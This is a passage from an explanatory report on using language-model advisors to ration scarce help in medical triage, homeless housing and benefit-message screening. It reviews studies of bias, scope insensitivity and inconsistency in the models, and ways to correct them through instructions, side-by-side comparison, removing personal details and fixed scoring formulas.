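The rule now favours the single patient, although 1.1 fewer people survive on average. If concern for the worst off grew with the square of v instead, the rule would favour the four. The original version would also favour the four if all five patients started at 10%.

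A team that stays with the single patient is therefore not necessarily biased. It may be giving priority to need, which some of the ethical views discussed earlier support. If so, it should make the same choice for any patient with those odds, including one it has not met.

### Accuracy on single patients

Most tests of language models in triage measure whether they put each patient in the right category. Kirch and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 87 cases from training materials for the START triage system and its version for children. All except Mistral-7B consistently did better than random guessing.

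The models did best with neutrally worded prompts. Instructions to follow utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, made GPT-3.5, Mixtral and GPT-4 less accurate. START's designers had already decided how to weigh one patient against the others, so the models only had to apply their rules. Mentioning a moral theory may have led them to weigh the patients again instead of applying the rules.

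The commercial models mostly over-triaged and the open ones mostly under-triaged. Kirch and colleagues consider under-triage the worse error because it neglects a patient in need. But in a disaster, over-triage also neglects a patient, because it takes the team's time away from someone else. Each test question describes only one patient, so the scoring leaves out this other patient, who is a statistical victim. A model could answer all 87 questions correctly and still choose the one patient over the four.

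*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's triage ratings with nurses' ratings in American hospital records and found that GPT-4o seldom assigned level 1, the most urgent category. The nurses made their ratings quickly and with little information, so some of the disagreement may reflect their errors.

Newer models also under-triage more often when the danger is high. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers patients' questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of high-risk ones. The figures were 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because every error in the top category is an under-triage and patients in the bottom category can't be under-triaged at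 all.

Not all models tend to underestimate urgency, however. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence*, Grok 3 over-triaged 36.3% of 1,505 children, while nurses under-triaged 34.5%. None of the children belonged in level 1, so the study couldn't test whether the models would assign that level when they should. A hospital has to measure over-triage and under-triage in both the model it plans to use and its own nurses.

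### Staying with a patient or moving on

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a programme called In the Moment to build AI that decides as a particular medic would. The programme's researchers have tested choices closer to the 60-minute example. They describe medics by "decision-maker attributes", which are tendencies that affect a medic's choices when experts disagree.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 scenarios covering six attributes. One is continuing care, the tendency to stay with a current patient instead of switching to a new one. Another is utilitarianism, the tendency to try to save the most people, even if that means withholding care from patients unlikely to benefit.

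In one scenario, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when it learns of a second patient in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one. The first patient is an armed robber, and the second is the shop clerk he shot. When instructed to value continuing care, Llama 2 13B kept the robber on board.

Models generally followed instructions about continuing care more often than those about utilitarianism. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four newer models. With suitable instructions, these models gave the intended answer in 75% to 87.5% of tests on continuing care and 64% to 74% of tests on utilitarianism. The gap was only about one point for Llama 3.3 70B. The original dataset has 12 scenarios on continuing care and 21 on utilitarianism, so the difference could easily be due to the scenarios chosen.

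The scenarios mostly test one attribute at a time, so they don't show what a model would do when staying with a patient would mean more deaths. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the set to 200 scenarios, where GPT-4o's immediate answers matched 88% of targets for a strong attribute but only 22% for a weak one. A strong attribute can mean staying with the patient in one scenario and saving the most people in another, so the 88% average doesn't show which the model would put first.

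Later in the programme, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four attributes in 64 military medical staff for *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, including whether they would keep treating current patients or search for more. Each participant then saw decisions by different AI systems. When they had to delegate to one of two systems, they chose one matched to their own attributes over an unmatched one 85% of the time.

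This is good evidence that people prefer an advisor that decides as they do, but it isn't evidence that the advisor saves more lives. A medic who stays too long with each patient may trust an advisor that makes the same mistake. Another of the four attributes was how strongly a medic favours members of their own unit, which few people would want an advisor to copy.

According to DARPA (2023), the programme's second phase was originally reserved for mass-casualty triage, which would have been a natural place to check whether matched advisors save more lives. But *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), from Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, reports that the second phase is about cybersecurity and that its central measure is the share of decisions people delegate to AI.

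### Personal details and overloaded auditors

Personal details can change a model's triage decisions, sometimes because a user asks the model to consider them. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a car accident that injures a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Mistral-7B prioritized the thief by default, whose injuries were worse. When instructed to reward moral merit, it prioritized the other person.

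Patient details can also affect a model's urgency ratings when nobody asks it to consider them. Lee and colleagues changed only the sex and race in hospital records. Claude 3 Sonnet gave women an average urgency level of 2.68 and men 2.95, where a lower number means more urgent. With step-by-step reasoning, the averages were almost equal (3.07 and 3.09). Reasoning did not remove every difference in the other models, and GPT-4o's ratings still varied with race.

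*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, August 2026) tested whether a second model would catch such bias. The simulation used 2,304 pairs of patients competing for scarce hospital beds. The patients in each pair had the same medical details but differed in one personal detail, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. In one version, a single GPT-4o-mini model assessed patients, assigned beds and checked its own work. In the other, nine copies divided these jobs.

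Paired patients got different outcomes in 6.9% of cases with one model and 6.1% with nine, a gap that chance could easily explain. Arslan attributes all of these differences in outcome to the personal detail. But identical patients might also get different outcomes because the model's answers vary or because beds run out, so these rates may overstate the bias.

Dividing the work made problems easier to detect. The single model almost never flagged its own decisions, while separate auditors often flagged the decisions they reviewed. Still, 30% of the unequal outcomes in the nine-model version went unnoticed. That share was 18.4% when the auditors had enough time and 43.8% when they could review only one case per round.

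The overloaded auditors still judged the cases they saw about as well, but they saw only 65.6% of the unequal outcomes. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first, with refusals and decisions that mentioned a protected characteristic at the front of the queue, raised that to 91.7%. This ordering would help in a disaster, when human reviewers are also short of time. But these matched pairs, like the kidney choices in the previous section, can't reveal scope insensitivity.

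### Use in the field

Emergency services are adopting AI mainly for simpler jobs. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of American 911 centres were using, testing or considering AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted to use it first for routine work such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls.

Some AI tools already advise patients on how urgently they need care. A review from October 2026, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2% and over-triage rates between 8% and 29%, though the studies it covered defined errors differently. None of them reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. A tool that safely advises one patient at a time may still be no use for deciding between patients.

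Before using such a tool in a disaster, an emergency service could test it on variations of the 60-minute case. The service would first ask the tool to choose between the one patient and the four, then change the number of patients, the minutes of treatment remaining and each patient's starting odds. Those changes should sometimes alter the advice, but it should stay the same if the service only adds a name or says that the team has already met the single patient.

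## Benefits and housing caseloads

Housing and benefits offices ration help over months or years, and most of the people they can't help stay on a waiting list. In January 2024 Los Angeles had about 75,000 homeless people and 22,266 units of permanent housing, most of which already had tenants, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*. A caseworker who gets one household a home sooner makes another wait longer, usually without knowing which one.

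### From questionnaire to front door

The best-known American questionnaire for this work is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a thousand North American communities have used it. Its questions include where people usually sleep, how long they have gone without stable housing and whether anyone has attacked them since they became homeless. The answers produce the vulnerability score described earlier.

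In Los Angeles, a score of 8 or more out of 17 used to put someone in line for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with a case manager's help. People with higher scores had priority, but when a unit became free, a staff member called a matcher also considered what the caseworker said about each client and who was eligible for the unit, since some units are only for veterans or people with HIV.

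The VI-SPDAT questionnaire has well-known faults. Its creators have repeatedly said they didn't intend it for matching people to housing. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the score is a poor guide to how vulnerable people are. Los Angeles now uses it only to decide who is eligible, and has a revised version of the questionnaire.

The questionnaire also doesn't always record how many people are affected. The version for families includes a question on whether any child is six or younger. A family with four young children gives the same answer as a family with one, so the scope exponent for young children is zero on that question.

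### What happens when one file moves up

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines how a strict queue affects people near the cut-off. Suppose an agency has 100 flats. The 90 households with the highest scores get one each, and 40 households tie for the remaining ten, so each of the 40 has a 25% chance.

If a caseworker now moves a household from further down the list to the top, that household gets a flat and nine remain for the 40. Each of the 40 sees its chance fall from 25% to 22.5%, and these losses add up to exactly one flat. Nobody can say which of them would have got it, so the loser is a statistical victim even though the agency has a file on every household.

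An agency can limit this effect by reserving a fixed share of flats for each group, such as families or young people. Moving one family up the list would then not affect the young people, but it would still set other families back.

Two of the 13 Los Angeles policymakers in the study said that politicians can intervene in individual cases, and one added that staff then had to comply regardless of the client's score. Others suspected that clients and case managers exaggerate answers to raise the score. A case manager who does this helps a person they know at the expense of other people's clients. This looks like the identifiable victim effect, though it may also come from a duty to the client or pressure to show results.

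The claim that a vivid case note has the same effect is only an inference, because the Los Angeles interviews didn't test it. The large replications described earlier found little or no preference for victims with names and stories, so the effect of an ordinary note is probably small. This estimate doesn't apply to a client whom a politician or a newspaper has taken up, because staff then have reasons other than sympathy to act.

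The order of the queue also doesn't determine how many homes there should be. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Five Ways HUD’s Continuum of Care Funding Notices Would Undermine Effective Homelessness Solutions* (2026), the US housing department has repeatedly sought changes that would take assistance from 100,000 or more formerly homeless people. An advisor that only ranks a city's clients would not consider a cut of that size.

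### Language models and the St. Louis records

Pokharel and colleagues tested whether language models could do part of this work. They started with ten pairs of household profiles from an earlier experiment on lay people by Kube and colleagues. For each pair, eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose which household should get transitional housing, a scarce longer-term programme, and which should get emergency shelter.

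When given only the households' details, most models followed no consistent principle, favouring the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the one more likely to stay housed in others, much as the lay people had. When given only predictions of who would become homeless again, every model except GPT-3.5 mostly chose the lower-risk household, contrary to the official policy of putting the most vulnerable first.

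Giving transitional housing to the household with the best prospects isn't necessarily the efficient choice. Suppose it cuts one household's risk of returning to homelessness from 60% to 40%, and another's from 20% to 15%. The second household has better prospects, but the first household's risk falls by 20 percentage points, four times as much as the second's.

The harder test used real questionnaires collected in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the records confidential, the researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and a program turned its choices into a ranking. They did this twice per model. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

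| Group | Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Llama's two runs against VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek's two runs against VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household's place in line therefore depended heavily on which run the agency used. Random variation also lowers a ranking's agreement with any other measure, but it doesn't explain all of the disagreement with the VI-SPDAT. By the usual formula for noisy measurements, if two runs correlate at 0.48, each could still correlate with another measure at up to about 0.69. DeepSeek's rankings of single adults correlated with the VI-SPDAT at only 0.12.

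Pokharel and colleagues also compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions, because a ranking can differ from a flawed score without being wrong. They measured how often each ranking placed a household that received intensive housing help above one that didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT was right 69% of the time, Llama 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. For families and young people, no ranking, including the official scores, exceeded 57%.

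Llama's result for single adults is odd because its rankings tended to be the reverse of the VI-SPDAT's. They may reflect something that caseworkers notice and the VI-SPDAT score doesn't capture, but only 68 single adults received intensive help, so the evidence is weak. Who got a home also depended on whether a suitable one was free that day, which couldn't be predicted from any ranking of households.

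These models are far weaker than current ones, and the researchers didn't train them for the task. The results are a good reason not to give a caseload to an untested small model, but they are weak evidence about the best current models. They also don't measure the effect of a moving story, since the models read answers to set questions rather than case notes.

### Circular preferences

In their 2026 follow-up, Pokharel and colleagues looked more closely at the circular choices described earlier, in which a model prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A. Statisticians call this a circular triad. The ranking program has to break the circle, and a family's place may depend on how it does so.

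The researchers' 0-to-1 score for the rarity of these circles is called the coefficient of consistency. When a model has compared every pair among n households,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2

where w is the number of comparisons each household wins. The coefficient is then

1 − (circular triads / largest possible number of circular triads)

For an odd number of households n, the largest possible number of circular triads is n(n² − 1)/24. Five households make ten pairs and at most five circular triads. If the model's choices fit a perfect ranking, the households win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The number of pairs of wins, added across households, is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. Subtracting this from the 10 possible triads leaves 0 circular triads, so the coefficient is 1.

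Now suppose the comparisons among the bottom three households form a circle, so that each wins one and loses one. The win counts become 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. There is one circular triad, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The top two places are still clear, but the order of the other three is arbitrary.

A single inconsistent answer can lower the coefficient more. If the model ranks the five households consistently except that it puts the last above the first, the wins are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. This gives three circular triads and a coefficient of 0.4.

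A score of 0.8 isn't impressive on such a small test. A model that tossed a coin for all ten comparisons would average 0.5 and score 0.8 or better about 23% of the time. With 30 households, the number Pokharel and colleagues used for their first test, coin tosses would average only about 0.09.

As the researchers added households, the rankings from separate runs agreed more, but the coefficient hardly changed. More comparisons can therefore make a ranking more stable without making the judgments behind it less contradictory. In a version of the Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced households, circles arise mostly among near-equals and become rare in a long list. The language models didn't follow this pattern, so their contradictions evidently weren't confined to close calls.

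A perfectly consistent model can still be biased. Suppose five households have need scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a model adds five points to any file with a touching letter. If the last household's file has the letter, its score rises to 10 and it moves to the top. The wins are still 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, just for different households, so the coefficient is 1 and every new run would give the same unfair order.

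### What Los Angeles policymakers thought of AI matching

The researchers in Los Angeles showed the 13 policymakers a proposed matching system that uses past records to estimate which kind of help would most improve each client's chance of leaving homelessness. It then puts the client in a first-come, first-served queue for supportive housing, short-term help with rent, or other services, rather than ranking all clients on a single list. A caseworker's plea couldn't move a client up a queue unless someone overrode the system.

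In calculations based on past clients, the system would have helped about 300 more people leave homelessness, an increase of 2%, if matchers had always followed its advice. A matcher tempted to override the system would know exactly whom the override would help, but nobody could identify those 300 people.

By the end of the interviews, all but one of the policymakers thought AI could improve matching in some way. The exception objected that a computer would sever a human connection. Another worried that case managers under stress would treat the AI's suggestion as a rule. The policymakers overwhelmingly wanted a person to stay involved.

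Policymakers disagreed about what the system should aim for. One version gave supportive housing to each racial group at the same rate, and another made the groups equally likely to leave homelessness. One policymaker preferred equal housing rates, because a system trained on earlier results might repeat past neglect of Latino and Asian clients. Another pointed out that not everyone needs supportive housing.

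Many also distrusted the records. One said that the database doesn't always specify a client's disability, so it may not distinguish someone with a prosthetic leg from someone with schizophrenia, though they need very different help. Clients could lose out simply because their agency keeps poor records.

### Sorting messages for urgency

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already uses AI to bring some claimants to its staff's attention sooner. These tools ration caseworkers' scarce time but don't decide who gets a benefit. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) links understaffing to poor support and inappropriate sanctions (cuts to a claimant's payments).

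DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record from November 2025, describes a tool that processes about 25,000 letters and other documents a day. The software first removes personal details. A language model called BART then estimates whether the text fits themes such as suicide, domestic abuse and financial hardship. Staff receive a daily list of people who may be vulnerable and can look up the original letters.

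This design removes the claimant's identity but keeps the story, which is roughly right, since a threat of suicide is a reason to answer a letter sooner and a name is not. The remaining risk is that flags depend on how people write. The model may miss someone who describes a crisis in flat or indirect language, yet flag a fluent writer with a smaller problem. The record has no accuracy figures that would show whether this happens. Before launch, the developers tested the scanner mainly on invented letters, at least 15 for each theme, along with some public examples and two real letters.

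DWP has published figures for a second tool, which checks about two million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the tool adds up the weights of certain words and phrases in a message and flags it in red if the total suggests a risk of harm. Staff used to add these flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours, and they can still add or remove them. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the department's top official told MPs about plans for such technology in January 2025.

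In 2024, 15.3% of the tool's flags were correct, and it caught 79.7% of urgent messages. For every 1,000 messages it flagged, about 153 were urgent and 847 were false alarms, and it missed another 39 urgent ones. Reading six or seven messages to find one person at risk is probably worthwhile. But if each message takes two minutes to read, the false alarms take 28 hours of staff time, and everyone else waits longer for a reply.

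Both percentages depend on flags added earlier by staff, who had checked only messages with particular keywords. An urgent message without those words may count as non-urgent in the data. The tool may therefore miss more people than reported, and some of its false alarms may be real emergencies. People who don't describe their trouble in the expected words are the most likely to go unnoticed.

A flag from these tools can only bring help sooner. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is also testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. With that model, standing out can bring stress and scrutiny, so an unusual story could count against the claimant.

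### When a caseworker departs from the score

A caseworker who overrides a score may be swayed by having met the client, or may know something the score leaves out. One Los Angeles policymaker explained that a shared shelter can be the wrong place for someone who has spent years in jail, because it reminds them of jail. A matcher who doesn't offer such a client a shelter bed isn't neglecting them.

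The official rule can also conflict with the aim of keeping people housed. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which caseworkers sometimes gave more intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it. An advisor that treated every departure from the score as bias would discard the caseworkers' judgment.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override the rule only a limited number of times. Suppose two decisions and one override remain. Half the time, the most vulnerable household is also the one that would gain most, so an override achieves nothing. The other half, an override raises the chance of keeping a household housed by 20 percentage points on average. Saving the override for the last decision is therefore worth 10 points on average, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of at least 10 points.

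A household that would gain 8 points would thus be refused today but accepted if it came last. A sensible caseworker can give two similar families different answers, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove bias.

In the St. Louis records, caseworkers' overrides shifted towards whichever kind of housing had just gained free places, as the model predicts. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. A household's needs don't depend on the budget calendar, so luck may matter more than it should. But the researchers point out that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.

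The best way to tell whether caseworkers acted on knowledge or bias would be to track both the households they moved up and those they passed over. If the first group gained more from the housing than the second would have, the caseworkers knew something useful. Los Angeles often lacks the data for this. One policymaker said that staff mark a client as housed and seldom record whether the placement worked.

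Until such data exist, an agency can ask for the reason behind each override and have the advisor search the queue for other people it applies to. If a long time in jail justifies keeping one client out of a shared shelter, it justifies doing the same for every client with that history, including those whose caseworkers never mentioned it. A politician's call about one client, by contrast, applies to nobody else in the queue. An advisor trained on past overrides without their reasons would learn from both kinds of override.

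## Correcting the bias inside the advisor

To correct these biases, an agency can change the advisor's instructions, have it compare cases side by side, remove personal details from the files, or leave the weighing to a fixed formula. Much of the evidence on instructions and comparisons comes from Raiyan's experiments with $5 gifts. The models in those experiments answered as study participants, so the results are only a rough guide to how an advisor would behave.

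### Changing the instructions

The simplest correction is to warn the advisor about the bias. Before some of the models chose a gift, Raiyan told them that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, and gave the public's response to Jessica McClure as an example. People who received a similar warning from Small and colleagues gave less to the identified child and no more to statistical victims. The models gave the identified child as much as before but gave statistical victims 18 cents less, so the gap between the two gifts grew from 36 cents to 54.

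The paper's summary table nevertheless lists the warning as reducing the effect from 0.35 to 0.19. But 0.19 is the size of the drop in gifts to statistical victims, so it measures the harm the warning did, not the bias that remained.

The warning may have backfired because it described how people behave, and the models were told to answer as a person would, so a model could easily take it as a hint about the expected answer. In another experiment, the message called the preference irrational and told models to put money where it would do the most good. The effect was still 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 after messages that only described the preference, and differences that small could be due to chance.

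Models that rate the urgency of emergency cases also have trouble ignoring details when told to. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models children's emergency cases and told them to disregard facts such as insurance, housing and language. Adding one phrase about such a fact still changed some urgency ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, the rating changed in 16% of comparisons. Further training on emergency cases with nurses' ratings cut this to 5%, but larger models and models trained on medical text were not consistently less affected.

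An instruction to be fair can make ratings less consistent. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Telling the models not to let demographics influence them raised the share of pairs with different ratings from 13% to 34% for Mistral Small 3.2, and from 10% to 38% for GPT-4.1 Nano. For Gemini 3 Flash the share stayed at 11.7%, though the differences went against women less often.

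#### Asking for reasons

In another experiment, with 8,238 trials, Raiyan tested whether models give more equal gifts when they reason first.

| Instruction | Gift to identified child | Gift to statistical victims | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 17 cents | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 42 cents | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 29 cents | 0.28 |
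| Think about cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −8 cents | −0.05 |

Telling models to think about cost-effectiveness removed the effect, while telling them to think step by step nearly tripled it. But the two instructions overlapped, because the step-by-step version also told models to consider how many people they could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars. The cost-effectiveness version told them to consider lives saved per dollar, the extra good each dollar would do, and total welfare.

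An agency therefore can't assume that its own wording will work just because it mentions effectiveness. Raiyan recommends a standing instruction to reason about impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and cost-effectiveness. That wording overlaps with both versions, but the experiments didn't test it.

The explanation for the increase is also uncertain. Raiyan suggests that each emotional sentence a model writes leads to a more emotional next one, but acknowledges that someone still has to check this against the models' written reasoning. The answer format put the gift first and the reasons last, so a model that followed it exactly, without any hidden reasoning, would have chosen the gift before writing any explanation.

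Equal gifts don't show that a model counts people properly either. The statistical appeals describe millions of hungry people, so a model that gives the same amount to them as to one child could have k = 1 and α = 0. An advisor with those values would rate saving one patient the same as saving five. The cost-effectiveness instruction removed the preference for the identified child in this task, but the experiment provides no estimate of α.

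Studies of triage have found conflicting effects of step-by-step reasoning. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) reports that it greatly reduced bias by sex and race, and sometimes eliminated it. Young and Matthews found that it lowered all five models' agreement with human triage ratings and made four of them more likely to rate paired patients differently. Gemini 3 Flash put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, a result so odd that it may come from the researchers' software misreading the longer answers. These studies tested the effect of demographic details rather than moving stories, but they give agencies another reason to test the exact model and prompt they plan to use.

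Earlier parts of a conversation may also affect this bias. Before asking models how much to give, Raiyan had them either solve five arithmetic problems or name their feelings about things such as a newborn kitten. The models gave the identified child $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the emotional exercise, while their gifts to statistical victims hardly differed.

Arithmetic may have reduced the effect much less than the summary table's drop from 0.51 to 0.08 suggests. The 0.51 was measured after the emotional exercise, and no group of models went without an exercise. In two of the other experiments, the effect without any intervention was only about 0.15. The more useful lesson for an agency is to start a new conversation for each decision, so that one distressing case can't affect the advice on the next.

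### Comparing cases side by side

Marks and Vollberg's money ratings show how much a side-by-side view can change a model's answers. The researchers asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted the ratings with an exponent that works like α. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the sums in three ways.

| How the model rated the sums | Exponent | £12 compared with £1 |
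|---|---|---|
| Each sum in a separate prompt | 0.16 to 0.20 | about 1.5 times as strong |
| One sum at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2 to 4 times |
| All the sums in one prompt | 0.87 to 0.98 | 9 to 11 times |

A second task, about share price movements, produced the same pattern. Part of the change may come from the format, because a model that writes 40 ratings in one reply can spread them evenly along the scale. Showing a model its earlier ratings one prompt at a time avoids this problem, but with that method the ratings became only partly proportional and varied widely from run to run.

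These results don't show that a model would value lives in proportion to their number. The sums differed in only one respect, while real cases also differ in age, chance of survival and how much someone has written about them. The tasks involved no victims, so they provide no evidence about k. Ratings can also be a poor guide to decisions. Most of the models rated feelings about money very unevenly when they saw one sum at a time, but when choosing between a gamble and a sure sum, they usually picked the one with the higher expected value.

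A comparison that includes a touching story may even strengthen the bias. When Raiyan showed models one appeal at a time, they gave $2.94 to the identified child and $2.78 to statistical victims, a ratio of 1.06. In the $5 split described earlier, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the general fund, a ratio of 1.9. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because only the split forces a choice between recipients. But an agency with a fixed budget faces the same kind of choice.

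According to the summary table, however, side-by-side comparison halves the effect, from 0.14 to 0.07. The 0.07 comes from comparing models that saw only the identified child with models that saw both causes, not from comparing what the two causes received.

Comparing cases can also lead the advisor to favor whichever comes first or last. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose one hotel room from each pair. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, and larger models also favored one position, though less strongly. An agency can show the advisor each pair in both orders and treat a choice that changes with the order as a tie.

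### Removing personal details

Removing names and photographs from an advisor's input prevents it from responding to them. Young and Matthews tested this approach by deleting each patient's name, age and gender. The share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash rated differently fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it rated identical cases twice (0.4%). The share stayed at 12% for DeepSeek V3.1 and rose from 44% to 64% for Nemotron 3 Super.

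Those last two results probably aren't evidence of bias, even though they look like failures. Without the name, age and gender, the two files in a pair should be identical, so the remaining differences are mostly random. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. When its ratings for a pair differed, it put the woman in the less urgent category about twice as often as the man before the deletion, and equally often afterwards. Nemotron may be too erratic for triage, whatever the file contains.

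#### Indirect cues and long descriptions

Other parts of a file can carry much the same information as the deleted details. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 indirect cues by adding sentences about them to emergency records and asking GPT-4o mini for urgency ratings. Each cue had two opposite versions, such as private insurance and no insurance. For about three-quarters of the cues, the two versions led to different average ratings. Some cues moved the ratings in the same direction in both versions, as if mentioning the subject at all made a difference.

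The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with equally urgent cases. The model could therefore give White patients an advantage even if race was left out of the files.

However, some of these cues are medically relevant. A patient who left hospital within the past two weeks may have a complication, and one who put off care because of the cost may be sicker by the time they arrive. A nurse might reasonably take either fact into account, so a change in the rating isn't always an error.

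The length and tone of a description can also affect a model's choices. Reusens and colleagues inferred from the hotel choices how much extra each model would pay for a harbour view. A longer description that mentioned sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled that amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Leaving out the list of what the hotel's club offered roughly halved what all three would pay for club access.

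The longer descriptions also added information, since a guest may well pay for breakfast and evening cocktails. Hotel rooms are also very different from housing files. But the results make it plausible that a household with a full page of notes would get an unfair advantage over one with a single line.

#### What deletion loses

Deleting personal details can also make an advisor less accurate. Young and Matthews measured agreement with human triage ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without names, ages and genders, agreement fell only from 0.60 to 0.58 for Gemini 3 Flash, but from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron. The loss of age may explain part of this, because the same chest pain is more worrying at 75 than at 25. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* describes removing sex and race as reasonable for triage, but notes that sex matters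 in some clinical tasks because symptoms can differ between men and women.

In a housing file, the sentences most likely to move a reader may also describe the person's need. Fear of a violent partner is a reason to find someone a safe home quickly. Deleting any mention of that fear as an emotional detail would harm the people the service is supposed to protect.

An agency could keep such facts by having one model turn each file into a form with fixed fields and showing the advisor only the form. In the lung case, the form would record that the patient had become too weak to lift a child, without mentioning the grandson. A fact missing from the file should appear as "unknown", since a blank that counts as "no" would penalise people with incomplete records. However, the model that fills in the form still reads the story and may exaggerate the need described in it. The form may also have no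 field for an unusual danger.

### Fixing the weights in a formula

A formula outside the model can control how much each fact counts, as the lung allocation score does. The model or a clinician estimates the chance that treatment will work, p, and the number of people it would help, N. Ordinary software then calculates

score = k × p × N^α

Suppose a budget can pay either for an attempt to rescue a named patient, with a 0.6 chance of success, or for a programme certain to save five statistical lives. The patient scores 0.6 × k and the programme scores 5^α, so the patient scores higher when k is greater than 5^α / 0.6.

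| α | The patient beats five people if k is above | If k = 3, the smallest group that beats the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 2 |

With k = 3 and α = 0.3, the patient scores 1.8 and the programme 1.6, so the advisor favours the patient. Correcting either number to 1 reverses the advice. If only α is corrected, the programme scores 5 and the patient 1.8. If only k is corrected, the programme scores 1.6 and the patient 0.6.

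Correcting only k or only α can still lead to bad advice in other cases. Suppose k is 1 but α remains 0.3, and the choice is between saving five people for certain and treating ten people who each have a 0.6 chance of being saved. The scores are 1.6 and 1.2, so the formula favours the five, although treating the ten would save six people on average. If α is 1 but k remains 3, the formula favours a named patient with a 0.6 chance of being saved over an unnamed patient whom treatment would certainly save.

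The result also depends on whether the exponent applies to N alone or to the expected number of lives saved, p × N. At α = 0.3, applying it to p × N lowers the premium the named patient needs to be chosen over the five from 2.7 to 1.9. At α = 1, the two versions give the same answer.

A moving story can still influence the estimate of p, but the error is limited because p cannot exceed 1. Even if a letter led the model to raise the patient's chance from 0.6 to 1, the patient would lose by 5 to 1 with k and α set to 1. The error has the same effect as a premium of 1.7, far below the 8.3 needed to win. It could easily decide a closer contest, such as one against another patient with a 0.7 chance. Errors in N can be much larger because N has no upper limit. One example would be counting all 1,500 women in Oregon, when most of their babies would have survived without the programme.

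Some evidence suggests that simple rules can allocate better than language models. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), 20 models assigned tasks to 12 recipients, all smaller models. The score was the return on the work multiplied by how equally the tasks were shared. The best model scored 30.1, compared with 36.5 for a rule that gave each task to the recipient with the fewest so far and 31.2 for a rule that favoured the most productive recipients. Random assignment scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the 20 models.

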